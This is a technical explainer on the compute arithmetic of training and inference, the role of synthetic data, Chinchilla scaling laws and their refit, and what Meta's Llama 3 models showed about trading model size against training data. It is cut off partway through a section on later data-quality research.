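# The compute cost of synthetic training data, and what Llama 3 showed about data and model size

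## Training, inference and synthetic data

Companies that develop large language models increasingly train new ones on synthetic data, which is text written by existing models. Producing this text is a form of inference, which means running a finished model without changing it. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, discussed the practice in the *Mark Zuckerberg* episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast in April 2024, when his company released the first Llama 3 models. Nobody had yet built a data centre that draws a gigawatt, which Zuckerberg compared to the output of a sizeable nuclear power plant, and the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that a company could spread the training of one model over several sites. Zuckerberg answered that in future more of what people call training may be "more along the lines of inference generating synthetic data", which the developer then feeds into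 the model. He called the future ratio between the two kinds of work an open question.

Synthetic data can be generated at separate sites because copies of a finished model can write text without exchanging anything, whereas the chips in a training run have to combine their results constantly. Zuckerberg considered generating data "more inference than training", but said that a company doing it in order to train a model is engaged in a broader training process. Both descriptions are accurate, so a forecaster's or regulator's estimate of the computing used for a new model depends on whether they count data generation as training.

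### Tokens, parameters and the stages of training

A language model handles text in units called tokens. A token is often a short word or a piece of a longer one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. This figure varies with the text and the software that splits it into tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) prepared a collection of web pages for the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, and its 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 0.7 words per token.

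A model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and its size is its parameter count. Kaplan and colleagues worked with models of up to 1.5 billion parameters. Four years later, Meta's Llama 3 family included models with 8, 70 and 405 billion.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the family, divides training into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. The text needs no labels, because the correct prediction is always the token that comes next. Meta pretrained its largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion tokens, or nearly 12 trillion words. A pretrained model has learned the structure of language and a great deal about the world, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

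Post-training is all the training after pre-training. Meta trained Llama 3 in several rounds, first on instructions paired with good answers and then on comparisons between better and worse answers. Many developers also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is adjusted based on the score for each attempt.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of computing work, or compute, is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Two rules of thumb convert the size of a model and a quantity of text into FLOP:

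- Training a model of N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP.
- Running it over D tokens takes about 2ND FLOP.

Nearly all the computation in a transformer, the standard design for language models, is multiplication by matrices, which are large grids of numbers. The parameters are the entries in those grids. In a forward pass, the computer turns a token into a list of numbers and multiplies this list by one matrix after another until it has a probability for every possible next token. For each token, the computer multiplies by each parameter once and adds the product to a running sum. That makes two operations per parameter per token, which gives the 2ND in the second rule.

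Inference needs only forward passes. The model generates one token, adds it to the text and runs again. The software stores intermediate results for the earlier tokens, so each new token takes one pass, without reprocessing the earlier text. The model must also process the prompt, which contains its instructions and material, so D in the second rule counts the tokens in both the prompt and the answer.

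Training adds a backward pass. The software compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. It then works from the last matrix back to the first, calculating how much the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly. It uses these quantities, called gradients, to shift every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

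The backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass, for a reason that one matrix is enough to show. The derivation appears in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook whose authors wrote it at Google DeepMind. Let W be a matrix of parameters with p rows and m columns, and let X hold the numbers that arrive at it, one row of length p for each of D tokens. The forward pass computes Y = XW. Each of the D × m entries of Y is a sum of p products, so the multiplication costs 2Dpm FLOP, and pm is simply the number of parameters in W. On the way back, the software already has the gradient of the loss L with respect to Y, and it computes two things from it:

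- ∂L/∂W = Xᵀ(∂L/∂Y), the gradient for the parameters, which it needs in order to adjust them
- ∂L/∂X = (∂L/∂Y)Wᵀ, the gradient for the incoming numbers, which it hands to the preceding matrix so that the same calculation can continue there

Each line is another matrix multiplication with the same three dimensions, so each takes another 2Dpm FLOPs. One forward and two backward multiplications add up to 6Dpm, and summing over all the matrices in the model gives 6ND. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026), a paper on comparing the internal workings of models, counts the three parts separately for the case where only some of a model's parameters are trained. The part that computes parameter gradients then shrinks in proportion to the number of parameters trained, while the other two stay at 2ND each.

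The largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion parameters and was pretrained on 15.6 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that comes to 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reports. Running the model once over the same amount of text without updating its weights would take a third of that, about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Both rules leave out some computation. The largest omission is part of attention, the step in which a transformer relates each token to the others in the passage, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the passage's length. How To Scale Your Model gives the ratio of omitted to counted work as the passage length divided by eight times the model's width, the length of the list of numbers that represents one token. For a model with a width of 8,192, the omitted work is about an eighth of the counted work at 8,192 tokens and roughly equal to it at 64,000.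 The simple formula fits Llama 3 so well because Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens for the main part of pretraining and extended them to 128,000 only in a further stage. The rules also don't account for how long the operations take. Equal numbers of FLOP can take different amounts of time because a chip that writes text one token at a time often has to wait for its memory.

In a mixture-of-experts model, a common design, N in both rules counts only the parameters that are active for a given token. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a routing step sends each token through only a few of them, typically two. Adding experts therefore raises the total number of parameters but barely changes the work per token. If a model has 600 billion parameters and each token uses 40 billion, N is 40 billion, and using the total would overstate the compute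 fifteenfold. Llama 3 is dense, meaning that every token uses every parameter, so N is its total parameter count. Meta chose this design because it wanted training to be stable.

### What counts as synthetic data

Synthetic data is training data that a model has written or rewritten. A developer can prompt a model to write from scratch, which *BeyondWeb* (2025), a study of synthetic data for pretraining, calls the generator-driven approach, or have it rewrite an existing document. For example, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reproduces an instruction to turn any document into a full-length article in the style of Wikipedia. Many methods fall between these two. *It's All Training* (2026) started from 58,000 Wikipedia articles and generated almost 80 billion tokens in eight languages, or about 1.4 million tokens per article, so the articles can be little more than a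 starting point.

Human text that software has cleaned is not synthetic, because cleaning removes text without generating any. Meta's pipeline for Llama 3 stripped the HTML from web pages, removed duplicate pages and deleted any line that appeared more than six times within a batch of 30 million documents.

Human text that a model has scored is not synthetic either, although here the developer does spend compute on inference. Meta described its quality requirements to Llama 2, the previous generation, and used it to label whether sample documents met them. Running a large model over the whole web would have taken a lot of compute, so Meta trained a much smaller model on these labels and used it to score every document. The compute spent on labeling and scoring counts toward preparing the training data, but it adds no new text, and the documents used to train the new model are still written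 by people.

From here on, synthetic data means text that somebody generated in order to train on it. This excludes model-written text that enters a training corpus by accident, which happens because many web pages now contain such text and crawlers, the programs that collect pages, pick it up. The developer did not choose the model or the prompt for that text, check it before publication or pay to generate it, so its presence in a corpus doesn't indicate how much compute the developer uses to make data.

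The European Union makes similar distinctions. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Under synthetic data, the Commission asks developers to report data created for training a model "directly on the outputs of another AI model". This excludes the use of AI to clean or enrich data, and crawled pages have a separate heading. The category is slightly wider than the everyday meaning of synthetic data because it includes feedback that an AI gives during reinforcement learning. It is also narrower because it excludes machine-written descriptions of photographs, which count as enrichment, and synthetic datasets that anyone can download, which are reported as public datasets.

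These summaries confirm that leading developers use synthetic data, though the summaries do not disclose how much. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026), OpenAI trained the model partly on data from GPT-5, its o-series models and its GPT-4 family. It also used specialised models, some from third parties, to fill gaps in domains, languages and tasks where training material is scarce. The full text corpus exceeds ten trillion tokens. The document does not give the fraction that models generated, and the Commission does not require it. Developers need only place the total size in one of three very broad ranges. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 also lists synthetic data in the training mix. *Claude Opus 5*, an assessment of Anthropic's public summary by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, faults the company for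 not listing the models that generated its synthetic data.

Developers first used synthetic data in post-training, where they need limited amounts of material for a specific purpose and human writers are slow or expensive, and only later in pretraining. *BeyondWeb* cites work by the Chinese companies Moonshot and Alibaba and by xAI as examples of substantial compute being spent on rephrasing text at scale. It also notes that OpenAI singled out synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5. Because pretraining consumes trillions of tokens, generating data for it could take up a large part of the compute budget.

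### The two questions

Zuckerberg left open the question of how much compute goes into making data compared with training on it. The two counting rules allow an estimate based on the size of the generating model, the number of tokens it processes and the share of its output that the developer keeps.

The other question is whether data matters more than model size. By the rule for training compute, doubling either N or D doubles the compute, so a fixed compute budget can train a large model on less text or a smaller one on more. Only experiments can show which gives the better model. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of any increase in compute should go into model size. By their fit, a developer with ten times the compute should build a model about 5.4 times as large and train it on less than twice as much text. Llama 3 seemed to support using more data instead, since Meta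 trained its smaller models on far more text than that kind of calculation recommends and, by Zuckerberg's account, the 70-billion-parameter model was still improving at the end of training.

If a model of fixed size keeps improving with more text, a developer that runs short of human writing has a reason to spend compute on generating synthetic text. Patel raised a strong version of this idea later in the interview, asking Zuckerberg whether a model could repeatedly train on its own best output and improve. Zuckerberg thought it could, within the limits of the model's architecture. He did not expect 8-billion-parameter models to catch up this way with the best models of several hundred billion parameters.

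## What Llama 3 showed about data and model size

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any new compute on a larger model. That advice held for about two years. In 2022, a team at DeepMind, Alphabet's London AI laboratory, ran a larger set of experiments and concluded that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Meta's 2024 Llama 3 results attracted attention because the company had trained its smaller models on many times more data than DeepMind's rule recommends.

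### The Chinchilla scaling law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula to the models' final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The other five letters are fitted constants. Researchers call this the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test its advice.

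The loss L is a logarithmic measure of how much probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 1.95 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−1.95), or about 14 per cent, for the correct token. Each part of the formula accounts for some of this error:

- **E**, the floor, is the loss of an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain which of several reasonable words a writer chose. The published value is 1.69.
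- **A/N^α**, the size term, is the extra loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters. The published constants are A = 406.4 and α = 0.34. Doubling the parameters multiplies this term by 2^(−0.34), or 0.79, and so removes about a fifth of it.
- **B/D^β**, the data term, is the extra loss that comes from stopping training after a limited number of tokens. The published constants are B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Doubling the tokens removes about 18 per cent of this term.

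Neither term ever reaches zero, so by this formula every extra token helps a little, however many the model has already processed. The terms are added together, so more text does not change the size term. With the published constants, a model with 8 billion parameters has a size term of about 0.17 whether it trains on 200 billion tokens or 15 trillion.

### The compute-optimal mix

Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so a developer with a fixed budget C can afford more parameters only by using fewer tokens. Suppose the developer makes the model 1 per cent larger and cuts the tokens by 1 per cent. The size term falls by about α per cent of itself, and the data term rises by about β per cent of itself. The change is worth making as long as the fall is bigger than the rise. The best mix is the point where the two balance:

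α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best size and the best amount of data for any budget:

- N = G · (C/6)^(β/(α+β))
- D = (1/G) · (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

Here G is (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). The two exponents add up to 1, and each is about one half if α and β are about equal. Four times the compute then makes it optimal to double both the parameters and the tokens.

This mix is called compute-optimal, and Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated it in two ways that do not depend on the formula. In the first, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which size had the lowest loss at each level of compute. In the second, they fixed nine compute budgets and compared the losses of models of many sizes at each. The best number of parameters grows with compute C as C^0.50 by the first method, C^0.49 by the second and C^0.46 by the formula.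 Kaplan and colleagues' exponent was 0.73. Because the best numbers of parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate, their ratio stays nearly constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter in the team's table of recommended budgets. A model of 10 billion parameters, for example, should train on 205 billion tokens.

The DeepMind team traced part of its disagreement with Kaplan and colleagues to the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the parameters at each step. Developers lower it gradually, and a model does best when the rate reaches its lowest point just as the run ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every model, so their results for short training came from partway through longer runs, before the rate had come down. This made short training look worse than it is. Many of their models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, whereas most of DeepMind's had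 more than 500 million.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, about one token per parameter. The new analysis recommended a model of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for the same compute, so DeepMind trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla answered 67.6 per cent correctly and Gopher 60.0 per cent. This is good evidence that Gopher was too large for the amount of data it was trained on. It is weaker evidence for the exact ratio of tokens to parameters, because the team had only these two comparable runs at that scale and had also changed the optimiser, the procedure that uses gradients to adjust the parameters.

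The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that the compute-optimal ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. The ratio does not account for the cost of running the model afterwards, which is why developers deliberately train small models for longer.

### The corrected constants

The published constants contain an error that matters for judging Llama 3. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the results of 240 DeepMind runs from the positions and colours of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the same formula. Their constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658.

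They found two causes for the difference. The 2022 paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, and since the formula raises D to that power, the rounding inflates the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting software also stopped before finding the best values, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this.

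The published constants imply that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter, but DeepMind used 20, which its other two methods support. The refit also gives about 20. The runs determine the constants only loosely, and in the refit B has a standard error of 1,293, more than half its value. For training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the best ratio to between 4 and 40 tokens per parameter.

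Researchers have since proposed formulas that fit better. *Skaling* (2026) tested one against the Chinchilla law on runs left out of the fit. On one collection of runs, the new formula cut the error for larger models by about two thirds, but for the most distant extrapolations it did only about 6 per cent better. Any scaling law is least reliable far from the runs it was fitted to, and Llama 3 is far outside the range of DeepMind's runs.

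### The small Llama 3 models

Meta (2024) announced the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models (8B and 70B) on 18 April 2024, both pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens. Meta gave the Chinchilla-optimal amount of data for the 8B as about 200 billion tokens, but found that performance kept improving with up to two orders of magnitude more. Both models "continued to improve log-linearly" up to 15 trillion tokens.

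Log-linear improvement means that each doubling of the data adds roughly the same amount to performance. Going from 7.5 to 15 trillion tokens helps as much as going from 1 to 2 trillion, but takes 7.5 times as much compute. Meta did not specify which measure of performance it meant. For the loss, the Chinchilla law predicts a smaller gain from each doubling. With the published constants, the 8B's loss falls by 0.050 between 200 and 400 billion tokens and by 0.018 between 7.5 and 15 trillion. In both cases the model keeps improving, but each further gain takes more compute. According to Meta's model card, pretraining the 8B took 1.3 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. At the same speed, 200 billion tokens would have taken about 17,000 hours.

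*Andrej Karpathy's Llama 3 review*, by Willison, quotes Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, as noting that Llama 3 8B was trained on 75 times more data than the Chinchilla law would suggest. That multiple comes from dividing the model's 15 trillion training tokens by 200 billion, Meta's figure for the Chinchilla-optimal amount. A strict 20 tokens per parameter would give 160 billion tokens and a multiple of 94. Karpathy also wrote that most models in use might be undertrained by a factor of 100 to 1,000 or more, as The Decoder reported in *Current LLMs "undertrained by a factor of maybe 100-1000X or more"*.

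He meant undertrained relative to convergence, the point at which more training stops helping. He said explicitly that the Chinchilla law gives the compute-optimal point and does not show how far a model can go. A model can be far from convergence and still have used its training budget as well as possible. This was true of Chinchilla itself, since another trillion tokens would have lowered its loss.

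Meta also noted in its announcement that larger models can match the performance of these smaller ones with less training compute. The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much less. With the published constants, a model of 26 billion parameters trained on 2.3 trillion tokens reaches the same loss as the 8B model trained on 15 trillion, using half the compute. With the refitted constants, a model of 34 billion parameters trained on about 650 billion tokens reaches that loss with less than a fifth of the compute. Meta accepted the extra training compute because it wanted models that take little compute to run.

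### The flagship

For its largest Llama 3 model, Meta chose the size by running its own version of DeepMind's fixed-budget experiment, as described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. It trained models of between 40 million and 16 billion parameters on compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, found the best size at each budget, and extended the trend to the 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP it planned to use. This gave an estimated best size of 402 billion parameters, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta built a model with 405 billion parameters and trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens.

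Llama 3's largest model was trained on about 39 tokens per parameter, nearly twice the Chinchilla figure, but it was about compute-optimal by Meta's own measurements. In Meta's runs, the best number of training tokens grew as C^0.53, where C is training compute. With ten times the compute, the best number of tokens is 3.4 times as large and the best number of parameters only about 3 times as large, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters rises slowly with compute. Meta's data, tokenizer and training set-up all differed from DeepMind's, and any of these differences could affect the ratio.

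Meta extrapolated its trend to a flagship that used 3,800 times the compute of the largest run behind the trend. By comparison, Chinchilla used about 200 times the compute of the largest of DeepMind's fixed-budget runs. Meta also used its small runs to forecast the flagship's score on ARC Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. This supports the link between compute and performance, but it doesn't test the mix of tokens and parameters, since Meta trained only one model at that scale.

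An error in the balance between model size and data would have raised the loss only slightly. Meta found that the curve of loss against model size gets flatter around its lowest point as the compute budget grows, and the refitted Chinchilla constants show the same effect. With those constants, the best use of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP is about 620 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, but the predicted loss is only 0.001 lower than with Meta's choice. For the 8B model, the predicted loss is about 0.05 higher than with the best use of its own budget.

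Thomas Scialom, who led post-training for Llama 3, told the podcast Latent Space in July 2024 that Meta's choice also depended on the compute available when the run started in January, the scaling laws, and whether the finished model would be practical to run. He called it a trap to follow the Chinchilla ratio for a model that many people will use, because the number of training tokens doesn't affect the cost of running it.

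### Llama 3 8B against Llama 2 70B

Many people concluded from Llama 3 that data matters most. McGuinness, for example, concluded in *Data is all you need* that training high-quality models "requires massive scaling of data". Zuckerberg gave the most striking evidence on the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said that the smallest Llama 3 was nearly as good as the largest Llama 2, which had almost nine times as many parameters.

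Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B took about the same compute to pretrain. The 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP on 15 trillion tokens. Llama 2 70B took 8.4 × 10²³ on about 2 trillion, or 7.6 × 10²³ if its corpus was 1.8 trillion tokens, the figure in Meta's later paper. Llama 2 70B, with nearly 30 tokens per parameter, was much closer to the ratio of tokens to parameters that the Chinchilla law recommends. It was also still slightly better. In Meta's model card, the pretrained Llama 3 8B trails the pretrained Llama 2 70B on ten of eleven benchmarks, all except BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions.

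MMLU scores for the four pretrained models show the effects of size and data side by side:

| Pretraining | 7 or 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, about 2 trillion tokens | 45.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3, about 15 trillion tokens | 66.6 | 79.5 |

The large model scores 24 points higher than the small one in the Llama 2 generation and 13 points higher in Llama 3. Moving from Llama 2 to Llama 3 adds 21 points for the small model and 10 for the large one. Each step multiplies training compute by a roughly similar factor, between 7.5 and 10, and neither has a clear advantage. The benchmark's maximum of 100 also compresses gains near the top, so the smaller increase at 70 billion parameters does not prove that large models benefit less from data.

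Llama 3 also differed from Llama 2 in much more than the number of training tokens. Meta filtered its web text more carefully, used four times as much code, and replaced the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. On a sample of English, the average token grew from 3.17 to 3.94 characters. At those averages, 15 trillion Llama 3 tokens hold about nine times as much text as 2 trillion Llama 2 tokens, though there are only 7.5 times as many tokens. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* attributes the gains mainly to better, more diverse data and greater training scale, and does not separate their effects.

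One experiment in that paper isolates the effect of well-chosen data, though under favourable conditions. Meta ended the pretraining of an 8B model with a small amount of material from the training sets of two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The model's scores on held-out questions rose by 24.0 per cent on GSM8K and 6.4 per cent on MATH, while the same treatment made a negligible difference to the 405B model.

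The Chinchilla law gives a rough estimate of how much the additional tokens could have contributed by themselves. With the refitted constants, the predicted loss is 2.06 for Llama 2 7B, 2.02 for Llama 3 8B and 1.96 for Llama 2 70B. The extra tokens and the extra billion parameters therefore close a little over 40 per cent of the gap in predicted loss between the two Llama 2 models. Llama 3 8B closed 87 per cent of the gap between their MMLU scores. Loss and exam scores don't move in proportion, so the difference between these percentages doesn't measure data quality, but it is what one would expect if better text accounted for part of the improvement.

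Post-training also makes the comparison harder to interpret. After post-training, Llama 3 8B beats Llama 2 70B on all five benchmarks in the model card, including the programming test HumanEval, where it scores 62.2 against 25.6. Those margins are weak evidence of the effect of pretraining data, because Meta had also overhauled its post-training, partly by using answers written by models.

Nathan Lambert offered a simpler explanation on the day of the release in Interconnects' *Llama 3* (2024), a post in his newsletter. He multiplied each open model's training tokens by its active parameters and found that MMLU scores largely rose with the product. On this view, Llama 3 did well because Meta had more compute, and Lambert saw no sign that Meta used it more efficiently than its competitors. He also noted that the 8B model's data ended in March 2023 and the 70B's in December 2023, so the two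 models didn't train on identical text.

### Doubling the tokens or doubling the parameters

Doubling either the parameters or the training tokens doubles the training compute, so comparing the gains tests whether data matters more than size. The gain from doubling the parameters is the size term multiplied by 1 − 2^(−α), and the gain from doubling the tokens is the data term multiplied by 1 − 2^(−β). For the 8B with the published constants, this gives 0.175 × 0.21 = 0.037 for parameters and 0.084 × 0.18 = 0.015 for tokens. The table repeats the calculation for both models and both sets of constants.

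| | Llama 3 8B, published | Llama 3 8B, refitted | Llama 2 70B, published | Llama 2 70B, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size term | 0.175 | 0.173 | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.084 | 0.032 | 0.148 | 0.066 |
| Predicted loss | 1.95 | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.96 |
| Gain from doubling tokens | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.026 | 0.015 |
| Gain from doubling parameters | 0.037 | 0.037 | 0.018 | 0.017 |

After training on 15 trillion tokens, the 8B model would gain little from more text, and most of its avoidable loss comes from its small size. With the published constants, doubling its parameters would reduce its loss about two and a half times as much as doubling its training tokens. With the refitted constants, the ratio is about five.

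For Llama 2 70B, adding tokens is better than adding parameters under the published constants. Under the refitted constants, the two choices are almost equal, with a slight advantage for parameters, as expected for a model close to the compute-optimal mix. The apparent reversal between the 8B and the 70B is therefore partly due to the error in the 2022 fit, and only the 8B result is secure.

These figures are illustrative, because the constants come from models that DeepMind trained on its own text with its own tokenizer. None of those models was trained on more than 500 billion tokens, a thirtieth of the 8B's training data. Meta's longer tokens also make each prediction harder, so a loss measured on Llama 3's tokens is not strictly comparable with one measured on Llama 2's. The general pattern is that the more data a developer already uses relative to model size, the stronger the case for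 putting the next doubling of compute into size. This pattern is more reliable than the exact figures because it follows from the form of the law.

### The limits of training longer

Zuckerberg's account was more careful than many of the conclusions people drew from it. When Patel said that Llama 3 8B was better than Llama 2 70B, Zuckerberg corrected him, saying it was nearly as good. He also said that Meta had expected Llama 3 70B's learning to level off more than it did, and that training on more tokens would probably have made the model "somewhat better". Meta stopped training it to free the chips to start testing ideas for Llama 4.

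The Chinchilla law, with either set of constants, supports his doubt that an 8B could match models of several hundred billion parameters. With unlimited text, the data term disappears and an 8B's predicted loss is the floor plus its size term, which comes to 1.86 with the published constants. The prediction for a 405-billion-parameter model trained on 15.6 trillion tokens is 1.82. With the refitted constants, the two losses are 1.99 and 1.89, a wider gap. An 8B could not match even Llama 2 70B with the refitted constants, and would need about 60 trillion tokens to do so with the published ones. Llama 3 8B came close with 15 trillion, which again suggests that better text helped or that the law underestimates the benefit of very long training.

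Meta reported that a larger model beats a smaller one trained for longer with the same compute, so its results don't show that data matters more than size in general. They support the narrower claim that, when a developer has fixed a model's size, more text keeps improving it far beyond the compute-optimal amount, though this takes increasing amounts of training compute. A developer free to choose the size should increase parameters and tokens together, as Meta did with its flagship.

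## Later evidence on data quantity, data quality and model size

The claim that data matters more than model size may mean that a developer should use more tokens, better tokens, or more tokens per parameter. Doubling both tokens and parameters adds data without changing the ratio, and replacing poor text with good text changes neither the token count nor the parameter count. Comparing Llama 3 8B with Llama 2 7B cannot separate the effects of these changes, because Meta made all three at once.

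### Counting the cost of use

The Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned the problem round. The team, at the software company Databricks, fixed the loss that a developer wants and looked for the model that reaches it with the least compute over its whole life. If M is the number of tokens the finished model will process for its users, the quantity to minimise is

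6ND + 2NM

Model size N affects both training and inference compute, but the number of training tokens D affects only training compute. A smaller model therefore uses less compute on every token it processes, while the extra training needed to bring its loss back down happens only once.

Suppose a developer plans a 13-billion-parameter model and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens. Inference would take 5.2 × 10²² FLOP, compared with 2.8 × 10²² for a 7-billion-parameter model. Sardana and colleagues calculated that using the smaller model, trained on enough extra text to match the larger one, saves 1.7 × 10²² FLOP overall, or 17 per cent. The extra training takes less than a third of the compute saved on inference.

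Calculus gives the general rule. With the Chinchilla formula for the loss, lifetime compute is lowest where

α · A/N^α = (1 + M/3D) · β · B/D^β

The bracket equals lifetime compute divided by training compute. For a model that nobody uses, it is 1 and the equation is the Chinchilla condition. When use takes as much compute as training, the bracket is 2. At that point, making the model 1 per cent smaller requires 2 per cent more training tokens to keep the same loss. The smaller size saves 1 per cent of lifetime compute, and the extra tokens add 2 per cent to training compute, which is half the total, so the two cancel. With more use than that, shrinking the model further reduces lifetime compute.

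The size of the adjustment depends on how heavily people will use the model. If it will process 100 billion tokens, the best way to match a Chinchilla-style model of 7 billion parameters is to train a 6-billion-parameter model on 1.18 times as many training tokens. If it will process 10 trillion tokens, the best way to match a Chinchilla-style model of 30 billion parameters is to train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as many training tokens, which takes 28 per cent less compute.

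Training a smaller model on more data can save a larger share of money than of FLOP, because chips run further below their peak speed when generating text than in training. Sardana and colleagues assumed 1 per cent of peak speed for generation and 50 per cent for training. For 2 trillion tokens of use, a Chinchilla-style model of 70 billion parameters needs only 1.3 per cent more FLOP than the most compute-efficient model of equal quality, but it costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest one. A developer that keeps its inference chips busier would save less.

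Sardana and colleagues used the published Chinchilla constants, which contain the fitting error that Besiroglu and colleagues later found. Correcting the error strengthens Sardana and colleagues' case in the example above. With the refitted constants, the 13-billion-parameter model needs only about 260 billion training tokens, so inference makes up more of its lifetime compute. Replacing it with the 7-billion-parameter model then saves about 28 per cent instead of 17.

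The method assumes that a developer can forecast demand before training and has as much good text as it wants. Demand includes the developer's own use as well as customers', so M should also include the tokens a model processes when it writes synthetic data or attempts tasks in reinforcement learning.

### How long extra tokens keep helping

Hoffmann and colleagues had mostly trained models on fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues tested whether the advice holds far beyond that. They trained 47 models of between 150 million and 6 billion parameters on web text and code, without repeating any of it. They trained the smallest model on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, or 1.5 trillion tokens, and the others on at most 1,000 tokens per parameter.

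The loss kept falling in every case, though each further reduction took exponentially more tokens. Average scores on a large set of benchmarks followed the loss closely. The team also found that extra compute lowered the loss at about the same rate from 20 to 500 tokens per parameter, and that training was less efficient below 20.

These results count against a suggestion by the researcher Harm de Vries that a model below about 30 per cent of the Chinchilla size can never catch up, however much text it trains on. They do not refute the general idea of a minimum size, because the size term in the Chinchilla formula does not shrink with more training. With the refitted constants, the formula implies that a model with less than about 15 per cent of the compute-optimal number of parameters can never catch up.

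Sardana and colleagues then fitted the Chinchilla formula to their own runs, starting with those that had at most 100 tokens per parameter and gradually adding longer ones. The fitted curves became flatter as they added longer runs. A law fitted only to runs of ordinary length therefore overestimates how much additional tokens help in very long ones.

The flatter curves suggest that Meta's better text, rather than an unexpected benefit of very long training, brought Llama 3 8B closer to Llama 2 70B than the Chinchilla law predicts. Sardana and colleagues warned that the law would attribute too much of the progress between Llama generations to the number of tokens. The evidence is weaker at Llama 3's ratio of tokens to parameters, because only the 150-million-parameter model was trained that far and the formula fitted it badly.

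### Ratios in practice

The documented ratios show how far Meta moved from the Chinchilla rule, and for which models:

| Model | Parameters | Pretraining tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| LLaMA 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |
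| Llama 3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 214 |
| Llama 3 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 |

Frontier developers rarely publish the figures needed to extend this table to 2026. The nearest substitute is a remark in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) by Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Zuckerberg about Llama 3, and Jerry Han. They write that frontier models are up to 100 times overtrained relative to Chinchilla because developers want cheap inference for reinforcement learning and for customers, but they name no models. If they are right, the upper end is about 2,000 tokens per parameter, close to what Meta used in 2024 for its smallest Llama 3 model.

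For a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio of training tokens to parameters depends on whether one counts all the parameters or only those active for each token. A model that has 600 billion parameters, uses 40 billion of them for each token, and is trained on 15 trillion tokens has 25 training tokens per parameter, or 375 per active parameter.

### Better text

In an article published in September 2026, Patel and Han set out mainly to measure how much of the progress in pretraining came from data and how much from models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a public text corpus from that year and an open model recipe that reflected the publicly known techniques of the time, such as the architecture, optimiser and learning-rate schedule. They then trained models using different combinations of recipe and corpus at several compute budgets, up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

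Loss was not a useful way to compare the models, because the text a model predicts well depends on the corpus it was trained on. Patel and Han instead scored every model on OLMES, a collection of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions. These scores are noisier than loss, so they repeated runs with different random starting points.

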